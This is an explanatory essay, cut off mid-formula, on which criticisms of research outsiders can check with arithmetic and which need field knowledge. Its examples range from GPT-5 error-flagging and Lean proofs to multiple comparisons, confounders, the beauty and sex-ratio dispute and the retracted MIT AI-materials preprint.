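Many false alarms came from converting papers into plain text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the system flagged a correct formula. Another false alarm occurred when a paper used the letter Z for a quantity that usually has a different symbol, and the system flagged the definition as wrong. Anyone can dismiss the first kind of flag by looking at the original paper, but dismissing the second takes some familiarity with the mathematics.

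Several of the confirmed mistakes are contradictions within a paper. One team wrote that it had run 500 steps of a procedure but put 1,000 in a table. An "objective" mistake can also depend on knowledge of the field. Another paper gave the size of a well-known data set as 30 million pairs, when it has about 0.3 million, and nothing in the paper contradicted the larger figure. GPT-5 had no search engine, so it must have learned the true size in training. An outsider who uses such a system gets some of an expert's knowledge as well as a check of the arithmetic, but has to look up the data set, or ask someone who knows it, to find out whether the system is right.

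Logic alone rarely shows that a conclusion is false, but in mathematics it sometimes can. One of the papers contained a theorem that a certain procedure gives any two different networks different codes. GPT-5 objected to a step in the proof, which supports only the claim that the theorem was unproved. A human reviewer then showed that the theorem was false by finding a counterexample. It uses two networks, each made of two unconnected points, with the points labelled 0 and 2 in one network and 1 and 3 in the other. The theorem allows an updating rule that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The code collects the labels from before and after the update, without regard to order, so both networks get the code 0, 1, 2, 3.

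The human reviewers' ratings matched the model's less closely on which mistakes matter. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the reviewers marked 86 as potentially substantive and the model marked 76, but only 62 were on both lists. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves, and Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about these counts.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can now have a computer check every step of a proof. They rewrite the proof as code for a program called a proof assistant, most often Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally check every result.

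Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, explain that a small part of the program, the kernel, checks the proof. Users have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof, which can even be a language model's work. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives the example of the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon, who solved a problem with a $1,000 prize from Paul Erdős and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. Other people can export a Lean proof and check it independently.

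Checking a proof with a computer program requires about as little knowledge of the subject as any check can. Someone who has never studied the subject of a theorem can run the program and learn whether the proof is valid. A valid proof also establishes its conclusion, whereas no check of a study about breakfast could establish that the study's conclusion is true.

Lean checks the theorem that somebody typed, which may differ from the one they had in mind. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers no more than 2 apart, such as 11 and 13, but forgets to specify that the two primes in a pair must be different. The typed statement is easy to prove, because there are infinitely many primes and each can be paired with itself. Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many pairs like 11 and 13.

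Brown and Heathers made a similar slip when they mistook a scale of several questions for a single question. Their arithmetic was correct, but the numbers did not mean what they thought. A reader who knows what a prime number is could catch the mathematician's slip by reading one line of code. In research mathematics, though, a single term in a theorem may depend on dozens of earlier definitions, and it can take a specialist to tell whether those definitions match what mathematicians mean by the term. The specialist no longer has to check the proof, which is often far longer than the statement, but someone who doesn't know the subject still cannot check the definitions.

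## Multiple comparisons and selection bias

An outsider can do the arithmetic for multiple comparisons and selection bias, but the paper may not contain the numbers it requires. Multiple comparisons are a problem when a team runs so many tests that some are likely to look significant by chance, and checking for this requires knowing how many tests to count. Selection bias occurs when the people in the data differ from the people the conclusion is about, and estimating its effect requires knowing how far the missing people differ from the rest.

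### The chance of at least one false positive

Suppose a high-fibre breakfast changes nothing, and the team tests its effect on 20 outcomes, such as total intake, weight and sleep. At the 0.05 threshold, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 per cent. That leaves a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive. For m independent tests at a threshold of α, the chance is:

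1 − (1 − α)^m

The *familywise error rate* is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests, called the family. If the tests are independent, each uses a 5 per cent significance threshold, and there are no real effects to find, the rate is 14 per cent for 3 tests and over 99 per cent for 100.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5 per cent by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests has to reach 0.0025. *A reckless guide to P-values* (Lew, 2019) applies this to a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne, and only the green ones give a significant result. A p-value of 0.003 for green jelly beans would be significant in a single test, but not after the correction.

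Treating the outcomes as independent is an assumption about the subject. People who snack less probably also take in less energy, and outcomes that move together give fewer separate chances of a false positive. If all 20 outcomes always moved together, the chance of at least one false positive would be 5 per cent, not 64. A critic who knows only the number of outcomes can therefore give a worst case. The critic still has to decide which tests to count, and whether to correct for them at all.

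### Rothman's case against adjusting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman opposes routine correction. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, gives an argument with three premises:

- A stricter threshold lets through fewer false positives but misses more real effects.
- Routine correction makes sense only if chance is the default explanation for whatever we observe, an assumption he calls the "universal null hypothesis".
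- Empirical research assumes the opposite, that nature follows regular laws.

He concludes that researchers who study nature, as opposed to random numbers, will make fewer errors of interpretation if they do not correct.

Andrew Frane disputes the second premise. The Bonferroni correction limits false positives even when some effects are real, so a researcher can use it without believing that every effect is due to chance.

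Whether Rothman's conclusion holds depends on how many effects are real. In the earlier example of 100 changes to breakfast, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005. A test that detects 80 per cent of real effects at the first threshold detects only about 25 per cent at the second.

| Changes that really work | Average errors without correction | Average errors with correction |
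|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 missed, 5 false | 0.8 missed, almost none false |
| 10 in 100 | 2 missed, 4.5 false | 7.5 missed, almost none false |
| 50 in 100 | 10 missed, 2.5 false | 37.5 missed, almost none false |

The two policies produce the same number of errors when about 8 of the 100 changes work. Rothman is right if more than that work and wrong if fewer do, so choosing between the policies requires a prior estimate of how many work.

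Adding up the errors also treats missed effects and false ones as equally bad, though they may not be. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) derives the right amount of correction from what research costs. With published figures for the costs of clinical trials, the model gives thresholds that are stricter than those with no correction but looser than those of some current procedures.

### Which claim the tests support

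The psychologist Mark Rubin thinks the need for correction depends on what the researchers conclude. In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024), he imagines a study of whether men and women have different attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, with p-values of 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150.

If the researcher concludes that men and women differ over at least one of the three sciences, any of the three tests could have produced that conclusion by chance. The error rate is then 14 per cent, and the researcher should lower the significance threshold to about 0.017. If the researcher concludes only that men and women differ over biology, only the biology test could have produced the mistake. The error rate is then 5 per cent, however many other tests the study contains, so Rubin sees no reason to correct. He would also not correct for the claim that they differ over all three, because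 all three tests would have to be significant.

It seems, then, that outsiders can simply read the conclusion and count the tests that could have produced it. This sometimes works well. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to rankings of AI models. A ranking of 10 models involves 9 tests if the claims compare only neighbours in the ranking, and 45 if they compare every pair.

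The rule is less helpful when researchers hide some of their tests. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who compares two groups and gets a p-value of 0.061, removes one outlier, gets 0.032, and reports only the second result. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that the error rate must cover everything the researcher did. With two tests, the formula gives 9.8 per cent. Rubin replies that the researcher asserted only the second result, and that the error rate for that test is still 5 per cent. He compares this to testing 20 athletes for drugs and publishing only the one positive result, which does not make that athlete's test less accurate.

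Rubin is right about the test, but a reader wants to know whether the athlete took drugs. If all 20 athletes are clean and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean athletes, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one positive result to publish. Someone who sees only that result will overestimate the strength of the evidence. Rubin accepts that hiding null results can bias what people conclude about the subject.

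He also raises a problem for critics who side with Mayo. Nobody knows how many more analyses the researcher would have tried if the second had failed, so nobody knows what m to put in the formula. The figure of 9.8 per cent is also unreliable because the two tests are far from independent. They use the same people apart from one outlier, so the true rate for just those two is probably much closer to 5 per cent.

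*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper about AI models, gives a sensible rule for choosing the family of tests to correct for. The family should include every test from which the researchers could have picked the best result, and exclude any hypothesis they fixed in advance. An outsider can apply this rule if the team published its plan beforehand. Otherwise, the critic has to work out which tests the team could have run.

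### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that multiple comparisons can be a problem even when researchers ran only one analysis. Researchers accused of multiple comparisons often give that defense, and Gelman and Loken accept that it is usually true. But a p-value describes what would happen in other samples, so it depends on what the researchers would have done with other data. If different data would have led them to a different test, that test also counts as a comparison, even though they never ran it.

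For example, half the people in the breakfast study might be women. The team sees in its graphs that the results of the two diets differ mainly among women, so it tests only the women. With other data it would have tested the men, or everybody. If breakfast makes no difference, the chance that at least one of these three tests would be significant is about 11 per cent, even though the team ran only one and may believe it had no choice.

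Gelman and Loken discuss a 2013 study in which Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. They had combined the two colours, but a result for red alone or pink alone would also have fit their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and called this standard practice, while a US government health website listed days 10 to 17. Another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the other days. Beall and Tracy answered that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones.

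In *scientific surprise two step*, Gelman (2014) counts himself among the outsiders in these disputes. He and Loken kept to psychology partly because readers can follow the cases without knowing much about drugs, genes or brain imaging. But even in psychology they needed some knowledge of the field. Researchers could choose which days to count as peak fertility because the field had not settled on one set, and Gelman and Loken had to compare papers to find that out.

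Judging another of Gelman and Loken's cases takes more knowledge of the subject. Researchers studying men's arm size and their views on redistributing wealth found a significant result in their American sample only after dropping two survey questions. They explained that the questions described European-style intervention in markets and might sound odd to Americans. Gelman and Loken grant that such decisions "may make perfect sense" and object only that the researchers made them in response to the data. Someone who knows American opinion surveys could judge whether most researchers would have dropped those questions anyway.

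The epidemiologists Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, consider the worry about multiple comparisons unwarranted. They complain that people outside epidemiology are especially prone to doubt a finding because of its context instead of the methods that produced it. The data are the same no matter when the investigator thought of the hypothesis, but researchers who cite a p-value are relying on a claim about how often chance would produce such a result, and their freedom to choose the analysis affects how often it would.

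A critic can imagine forking paths in almost any study without a published plan, so the objection is easy to raise, but it is hard to tell how much it matters. Gelman and Loken say that it would matter little for a large effect measured precisely in a large sample. Judging whether a study fits that description takes knowledge of the subject. Gelman and Loken mostly argue only that the evidence is weaker than reported, and they allow that the general hypotheses may still be true.

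### A count that biology supplies

Geneticists have largely agreed on how many tests to correct for. In a genome-wide association study, they compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of points where people's DNA varies. They usually require a p-value below 5 in 100 million, which is 0.05 divided by a million.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, trace this threshold to a proposal that assumed 100,000 genes with five variants in each. Testing both versions of each variant makes a million tests. Geneticists later rejected the assumed number of genes as far too high but kept the threshold. Pe'er and colleagues (2008), in *Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies*, used real genetic data and also arrived at about a million independent tests for Europeans,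 and twice as many for Africans. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so tests of neighbouring variants partly repeat each other. This overlap is smaller in African populations, so the number of independent tests is higher.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto estimated the threshold by creating false positives on purpose. They took genetic data from about 3,000 British people, labelled a random half of them as patients, tested every variant and recorded the smallest p-value. They repeated this 10,000 times. Since the "patients" had no disease in common, any association was due to chance, and the right threshold was the one that the smallest p-value fell below in only 5 per cent of the runs. For the roughly 359,000 variants they used, that was about 2.2 in 10 million. They estimated that testing every variant in the genome would require a threshold of 7.2 in 100 million, equivalent to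 about 693,000 independent tests.

Suppose a geneticist picks one variant at random, tests it once and gets a p-value of 0.05. A single test needs no correction, yet Dudbridge and Gusnanto call it absurd to believe the result, because there was almost no reason to expect that variant to matter. Their m, which counts variants that nobody tested, is partly a way of recording that prior knowledge of genetics. Very few variants affect any given disease, as in the top row of the table of errors, which may be why correction suits genetics better than we would expect from Rothman's argument.

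The number of tests to correct for depends on the question as well as the biology. *Diversity and Scale*, a study of 2,068 traits in US veterans, treated them as 1,083 independent traits and divided the usual threshold by that number, which gave 4.6 in 100 billion. The number also depends on the method of counting. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* reduced 7.5 million variants to 431,896 independent tests and so used a looser threshold than usual, although the count by Pe'er and colleagues for Africans would suggest a stricter one. *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity in type 2 diabetes pathophysiology* covered six ancestry groups, for which other geneticists had argued for a stricter threshold. It kept the usual one because the extra associations this allowed looked like real but small effects. An outsider can check the division in all three studies but would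 struggle to say which count is best.

### What a response rate implies

Anyone can also calculate part of selection bias. Suppose a company emails its 10,000 employees to ask whether they eat breakfast. Only 15 per cent reply, and half of those say yes. The usual margin of error for 1,500 replies is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the company announces that between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent of its staff eat breakfast.

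That margin allows for luck but not for the 8,500 people who never answered. The company knows of 750 people who eat breakfast. If none of the silent employees do, the share is 7.5 per cent. If all of them do, it is 92.5 per cent. These limits are called Manski's bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. If a share r of the people reply, and a share p of those say yes, the true share lies between:

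rp and rp + (1 − r)

The gap between the limits is always 1 − r, the share of people who did not reply. Asking ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error, but the gap would shrink only if a larger share replied.

A critic can state the bounds without knowing anything about the staff, if those who replied told the truth. Narrowing the bounds requires knowing who didn't reply and why. For example, shift workers who start at 5 a.m. may rarely read email and also skip breakfast. If someone could show that the employees who didn't reply differ from the rest by at most 10 points, the range would shrink to between 41.5 and 58.5 per cent. The company might learn this by telephoning a few hundred of them.

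A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate. The error equals the share of people who did not reply multiplied by the difference between them and those who did. If 15 per cent reply and the difference is 5 points, the survey is off by about 4 points. If 70 per cent reply and the difference is 40 points, it is off by 12. An outsider can therefore object, on any subject, that a survey with a 15 per cent response rate is not enough support for a conclusion by itself, but judging the size of the error requires knowledge of the people surveyed.

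### Confounders and colliders

Researchers often try to remove bias by *adjusting* for a third variable, which roughly means comparing people who are alike in that respect. This works if the variable is a *confounder*, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

Headaches are a good example, because people with worse headaches take more aspirin and also suffer for longer. In these invented figures, aspirin shortens every headache by an hour:

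| | Took aspirin | Took nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mild headaches | 20 people, 1 hour | 80 people, 2 hours |
| 100 severe headaches | 80 people, 5 hours | 20 people, 6 hours |
| Average of all 200 | 4.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

Overall, those who took aspirin had headaches that lasted 1.4 hours longer. Comparing headaches of the same severity shows aspirin's true benefit.

Adjusting for a variable biases the result if the variable is a *collider*, something that both the supposed cause and the outcome affect. For instance, eating salt and having high blood pressure can both raise the level of protein in the urine. Among people with the same high protein level, those who eat little salt probably have another cause for it, often high blood pressure. Comparing people with equal protein levels therefore makes salt look less harmful than it is. Recruiting only people with high protein levels would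 create the same problem, as a form of selection bias.

*Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) uses four constructed datasets of 100 points each to show that one cannot tell from the data which kind of variable is which. Each dataset has a supposed cause, an outcome and a third variable. In all four, the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of the supposed cause, and the correlation between the supposed cause and the third variable is 0.7.

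| What the third variable is | Slope without adjusting | Slope after adjusting | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | 1 | 0.00 | 1 in total, 0 directly |
| Source of M-bias | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

In the confounder set, the supposed cause really adds 0.5 to the outcome, and the other 0.5 of the slope appears because the third variable raises both the supposed cause and the outcome. A *mediator* is a step on the way from cause to outcome, so adjusting for it removes the effect that travels through it. In the *M-bias* set, one unmeasured factor affects both the third variable and the supposed cause, and another affects both the third variable and the outcome.

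A critic with only the first two data sets would see the slope fall from 1 to about 0.5 after adjusting in both, but the adjusted figure is right in one set and badly wrong in the other. A critic can say "You failed to control for Z" about any study that left something out, but it takes knowledge of the subject to judge whether the criticism is correct.

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) reports that among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked during pregnancy die less often than those whose mothers did not. Smoking does not protect these babies. It lowers birth weight, while the small babies of non-smokers are small for other reasons, which may be more dangerous. A program can safely use birth weight to predict which babies will die, but if it adjusts for birth weight when estimating the effect of smoking,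 the result may make smoking look good for small babies.

### How far the order of events helps

An outsider can still find out when each variable was measured. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues recommend adjusting only for variables measured before the supposed cause. They made a second version of the four data sets, with earlier and later measurements of each variable. Adjusting for the earlier measurement of the third variable gives estimated effects of 1.00, 0.50, 1.00 and 0.88, all correct except the last, which is for M-bias. Some statisticians argue that pure M-bias is very rare in practice.

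The rule would have prevented the mistake about smoking, because birth weight comes after smoking. Applying it requires knowing only how the team gathered its data. But it cannot help with variables that nobody measured. Hernán and colleagues note that an expert may know of a confounder missing from the data, which an algorithm that ignores causes will never flag.

Random assignment, as in the breakfast study, helps more because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought of. Without it, causal conclusions depend on assumptions that Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe as inherently untestable and requiring strong domain knowledge.

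### Whether probability theory is enough

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, argue that ordinary probability modelling can answer any causal question. This might seem to make causal criticism a mathematical matter again. They are replying to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that causal questions need a vocabulary that statistics lacks. They think the disagreement is mostly about words, since people who call statistics insufficient often use "statistics" to mean only the study of correlations among observed variables.

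They write down one probability model for two worlds, the one that produced the data and one in which somebody intervenes. In the headache table, the people observed with severe headaches take more aspirin. In the other world, someone assigns the aspirin regardless of severity. If everyone took it, half the headaches would last 1 hour and half 5, an average of 3 hours. If nobody did, the average would be 4. The calculation uses only averages and gives the right answer, one hour saved.

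But it also assumes that both worlds have the same mixture of mild and severe headaches, and that aspirin has the same effect on people who were told to take it as on people who chose to. Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge that causal questions require substantial assumptions like these, and that their answer is valid only if the assumptions are correct. Their argument is about which notation can express the assumptions. Probability theory can describe all four stories behind the causal quartet, but the data fit each of them. In the headache survey, people who take aspirin might also tend to lie down in a dark room. Some of the benefit of resting would then appear in the same table as an effect of aspirin, and noticing this would require knowing what people do when they have a headache.

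## Critiques that need plausible effect sizes, measurement or mechanism

The objection about resting in a dark room depends on knowing the mechanism. Other objections depend on knowing how large an effect could plausibly be, or what a measurement actually records. A critic can often use mathematics to find which fact an objection depends on, but still has to get that fact from people who know the subject.

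### The odds before the study

In the example of 100 changes to breakfast, the share of significant results that were real depended on how many of the changes worked. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula. Let R be the *prior odds*, the number of true hypotheses that researchers in a field test for each false one. The tests flag some of the true hypotheses, in a proportion equal to their *power* (the chance of detecting a real effect). They also flag a proportion α of the false ones, where α is the significance threshold. The chance that a significant finding is true is therefore:

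(power × R) / (power × R + α)

With a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05, the results are:

| Prior odds (R) | Chance that a significant finding is true |
|---|---|
| 1 (one true hypothesis for each false one) | 94% |
| 1/10 | 62% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% |

Anyone can do this calculation, but choosing R takes knowledge of the subject. Ioannidis imagines a study that tests 100,000 genetic variants for links to schizophrenia. He assumes that about ten of them matter, based on what was known about how strongly the disease runs in families, so R is about 1 in 10,000. If the study has 60 per cent power, a variant that barely passes the 0.05 threshold has about a 0.12 per cent chance of being a real link. If 100 variants mattered, the chance would be about 1.2 per cent.

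The formula also assumes that false findings arise only by chance. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, which is the share of analyses that should have found nothing but are still presented as findings. If that share is 10 per cent, the chance that the schizophrenia variant is a true finding falls to about 0.04 per cent. Estimating the share takes some knowledge of how researchers in the field work.

Critics dispute Ioannidis's conclusion that most published findings are false. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply with the same main title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they call his argument partly circular because his model never lets a study provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis answered that his equations work for any p-value, not only those near 0.05.

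A finding is much more likely to be true if it passes a stricter p-value threshold. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 10 and the result passes a threshold of 0.001 instead of 0.05. The power of the same study drops from 80 to about 31 per cent, but the chance that the finding is true rises from 62 to 97 per cent. An outsider should therefore check how strong the evidence is before dismissing a surprising result because the field has a poor record.

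The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false. Real effects vary in size, and critics often know more about what size is plausible than about whether an effect exists.

### Whether beautiful parents have more daughters

In 2007 Satoshi Kanazawa, an evolutionary psychologist, reported that attractive parents are more likely to have daughters. He used data on 2,972 Americans from a survey that included a rating of each person's attractiveness from 1 to 5. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) reports that 56 per cent of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48 per cent for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points had a p-value of 0.015.

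None of these numbers is impossible. The statistician Andrew Gelman became suspicious because he had worked with similar birth data. Gelman (2007) recalled seeing very little evidence that sex ratios vary much, and certainly not by the 26 per cent that one of the papers claimed. He then used his knowledge of statistics to identify errors. One study reported only one of several possible tests, and another adjusted for mediators.

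Gelman and the sociologist David Weakliem made the argument about effect size in 2009. Neither was a demographer, so they took the plausible range from published research on births. In the passage that Gelman and Carlin quote, race, parents' age, birth order, season and similar factors change the proportion of girls by anywhere from less than 0.3 to about 2 percentage points. Poverty and famine can raise it by as much as 3 points, which makes sense because male fetuses are more likely to die in bad conditions. Gelman and Carlin expect any effect of beauty to be well under 1 point, partly because the ratings were rough.

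The rest of the critique needs only arithmetic. A difference of 8 points with a p-value of 0.015 implies a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a study of this size gives a significant result only when the estimate is at least 6.5 points. That is more than twice the largest effect of famine. If the demographers' range is right, any significant result from this study must greatly exaggerate the true effect.

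Gelman and Carlin describe two ways in which a significant result can mislead. A *Type S error* (for "sign") is a result in the wrong direction, such as finding that beautiful parents have more daughters when they really have fewer. A *Type M error* (for "magnitude") is a result that overstates the size of an effect. To find out how likely these errors are, they assume a true effect, imagine repeating the study many times, and look only at the repetitions that would be significant:

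| Assumed true difference | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 46% | 77 times |
| 0.3 points | about 40% | 25 times |
| 1 point | 19% | 8 times |

If the true difference is 0.1 points, a significant result is only slightly more likely to have the right direction than the wrong one. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a study would need about 39,000 parents in each group to have 80 per cent power.

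This argument is a support claim. Beautiful parents may have slightly more daughters than other people, but Kanazawa's sample was far too small to show it. The argument is also a conditional critique, and demographers had already established its condition.

Gelman and Weakliem doubted Kanazawa's result because of its size, although it had passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A letter writer in American Scientist (2009), which had published their article, complained that statisticians dismiss useful differences for missing an arbitrary threshold, but that complaint did not apply to Kanazawa's result.

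In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026), the psychologist Daniël Lakens and his colleagues argue that these error rates do not help researchers design studies or interpret results. They recommend other statistics, including the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be statistically significant. In Kanazawa's study this is 6.5 points, and comparing it with the 3 points for famine is enough to make the case against the study. But a critic needs to know the famine figure whichever statistic they use.

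### Where plausible sizes come from

Critics of the beauty study could draw on thorough research into sex ratios at birth, but most treatments don't have such good records. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* that published estimates tend to be too high, because significant results are more likely to be published. Experts who have read those estimates and hope the treatment works may also be biased.

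Gelman and colleagues suggest starting with the effect on someone for whom the treatment works as intended. In practice, effects will mostly lie between zero and that figure, so the critic halves it. Many people will not respond at all, perhaps because they never take the pill. For direct treatments, Gelman and colleagues assume by default that half the people will not respond, so the critic halves the figure again.

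Suppose a nutrition scientist thinks that a high-fibre breakfast cuts intake by 200 kilocalories a day when it works as intended. A reasonable guess for the average effect is then 50 kilocalories. The standard error of the difference between the two groups in the breakfast study was about 113 kilocalories, so a trial like it would find a significant difference only about 7 per cent of the time. When it did, it would exaggerate the effect about fivefold on average. The statistician can do these calculations only after someone supplies the 200-kilocalorie estimate.

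Experts may find it hard to supply such numbers. Gelman and colleagues tried versions of the method with three researchers who were planning studies. The researchers could easily describe the people who would benefit most and least, but struggled to say who would fall in between or how many would.

### The MIT preprint on AI and materials

A result of a believable size may still come from a measure that records the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. The doubts about diet questionnaires concerned their construct validity.

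Construct validity was one of several problems with a preprint (a paper that has not gone through peer review) by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment at a large, unnamed American company, which supposedly gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposes new materials and chose at random which teams got it first. Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product prototypes.

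Lahart (2024) reported in *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive* that the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu called the research "fantastic" and his MIT colleague David Autor said, "I was floored."

Checking the arithmetic would have raised little alarm. According to the text, the three waves that received the tool had 404, 419 and 195 scientists, but the averages per team in a table fit 403, 419 and 196. One scientist seems to be in the wrong wave, which is too small a discrepancy to explain the results.

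The measures were more vulnerable. Toner-Rodgers measured novelty by comparing the elements and atomic structure of each new material with those of more than 150,000 known ones. This works only for crystals, which he said made up 64 per cent of the materials. He measured quality by calculating how close each new material's properties, such as how much it bends light, came to the scientists' targets.

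Ben Shindel reports in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025) that Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist, was sceptical when the preprint came out, mostly because it is hard to define when a material is new. Shindel, who has a background in materials science, published his own objections in May 2025, on the day MIT disowned the preprint.

He argued that a single similarity score makes no sense across such different materials. A new metal alloy might closely resemble older alloys, while a new polymer (a material made of long-chain molecules, such as plastic) might differ much more from older polymers. The same score would then mean something different for each, and Toner-Rodgers did not explain how he had made the scores comparable.

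Shindel also thought that the quality index measured the wrong thing. Laboratories often want a material that is durable, cheap or easy to manufacture, and a single target number rarely captures such qualities. Some properties also vary by factors of ten or more. Suppose one material reaches 10 against a target of 1, and another reaches 900 against a target of 1,000. An index that used plain differences would rank the second as worse, because it missed by 100 rather than 9, even though it came much closer in proportion. A reader needs to know materials science to tell which properties vary this widely.

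### Which objections needed materials science

Shindel's other objections concerned whether the data were real, and several of them required no knowledge of materials.

| Shindel's objection | What a critic needs to know |
|---|---|
| One similarity score cannot cover every class of material | How much structures vary within each class |
| Closeness to a target does not measure quality | What laboratories want from a new material |
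| Few companies study metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials in such even proportions | The materials industry |
| The graph of similarity scores looks like one from a paper on drugs | Nothing special to see the likeness, but materials science to judge whether it is suspicious |
| Nearly every result is clear and significant | How messy real experiments usually are |
| A large company would hardly run such a trial and then give the data anonymously to one student | How companies usually behave |

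The objection that results are too clean can be raised in any subject, but judging it takes more than arithmetic. If researchers run ten independent tests of real effects, each with 80 per cent power, all ten will be significant only about 11 per cent of the time. With 99 per cent power, the figure is about 90 per cent. A critic therefore needs some idea of how noisy the data should be. Ioannidis similarly warns that in most fields, very large and highly significant effects may be signs of bias.

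The complaint that led to an investigation came from outside both economics and materials science. Dugan and Lahart, in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, report that Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. He thought the AI tool sounded too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. Elkan had experience of large companies as well as expertise in machine learning, having been a managing director at Goldman Sachs and led machine-learning teams at Amazon. The preprint raised what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, and Elkan was an expert on a part of it that neither the economists nor the materials scientists knew best.

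MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", or in the truth of the research. It mentioned misconduct but did not say what kind, and privacy rules prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review. Corning and 3M, the two companies Elkan had in mind, told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. Toner-Rodgers told other students that he had used real data from a company and had faked only the agreement allowing him to use it.

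Shindel went further than MIT and inferred that Toner-Rodgers had most likely made up the data. He admitted that he would be embarrassed if the data turned out to come from a real laboratory. His objections to the measures do not depend on that inference, because the novelty and quality scores might be meaningless even if the data were real. Those objections do not apply to the 44 per cent increase in discoveries, which came from counting the materials that the company judged fit for use in products, so a critic who rejects that figure has to doubt the data themselves.

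### Fisher's objection about smoking

Critics sometimes accept the numbers and the measurements but dispute what caused the result. In 1950 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that smokers had about nine times the risk of lung cancer that nonsmokers had. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the figure remained that high after they adjusted for many other variables.

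R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, thought that the association between smoking and cancer did not show that smoking causes cancer. He pointed out in *Cancer and Smoking* that, without an experiment, an association leaves two other kinds of explanation open. The early stages of cancer might make people want to smoke, or a common cause, "in this case the individual genotype", might lead some people both to smoke and to get cancer.

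Fisher was logically right that the figures on smoking, like the headache table, allowed several causal explanations. Genetics was one of his own fields, and he had some evidence that genes influence smoking. He cited data on male twins in Germany, in which identical twins were more alike in their smoking habits than other twins. But for his explanation to work, the same genes would also have to influence lung cancer very strongly.

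### How common the hidden cause would have to be

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) that the extra risk among smokers was too large for an indirect association to explain. Jerome Cornfield's argument depends on how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce that extra risk.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene explains the whole association. Let s be the proportion of smokers who carry the gene, n the proportion of non-smokers who carry it, and k the number of times by which it multiplies the risk of cancer. If people without the gene have a risk of 1 unit, carriers have a risk of k. The average risk is then 1 + s(k − 1) among smokers and 1 + n(k − 1) among non-smokers, so smokers appear to have a higher risk by a factor of:

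(1 + s(k − 1)) / (1 + n(k − 1))

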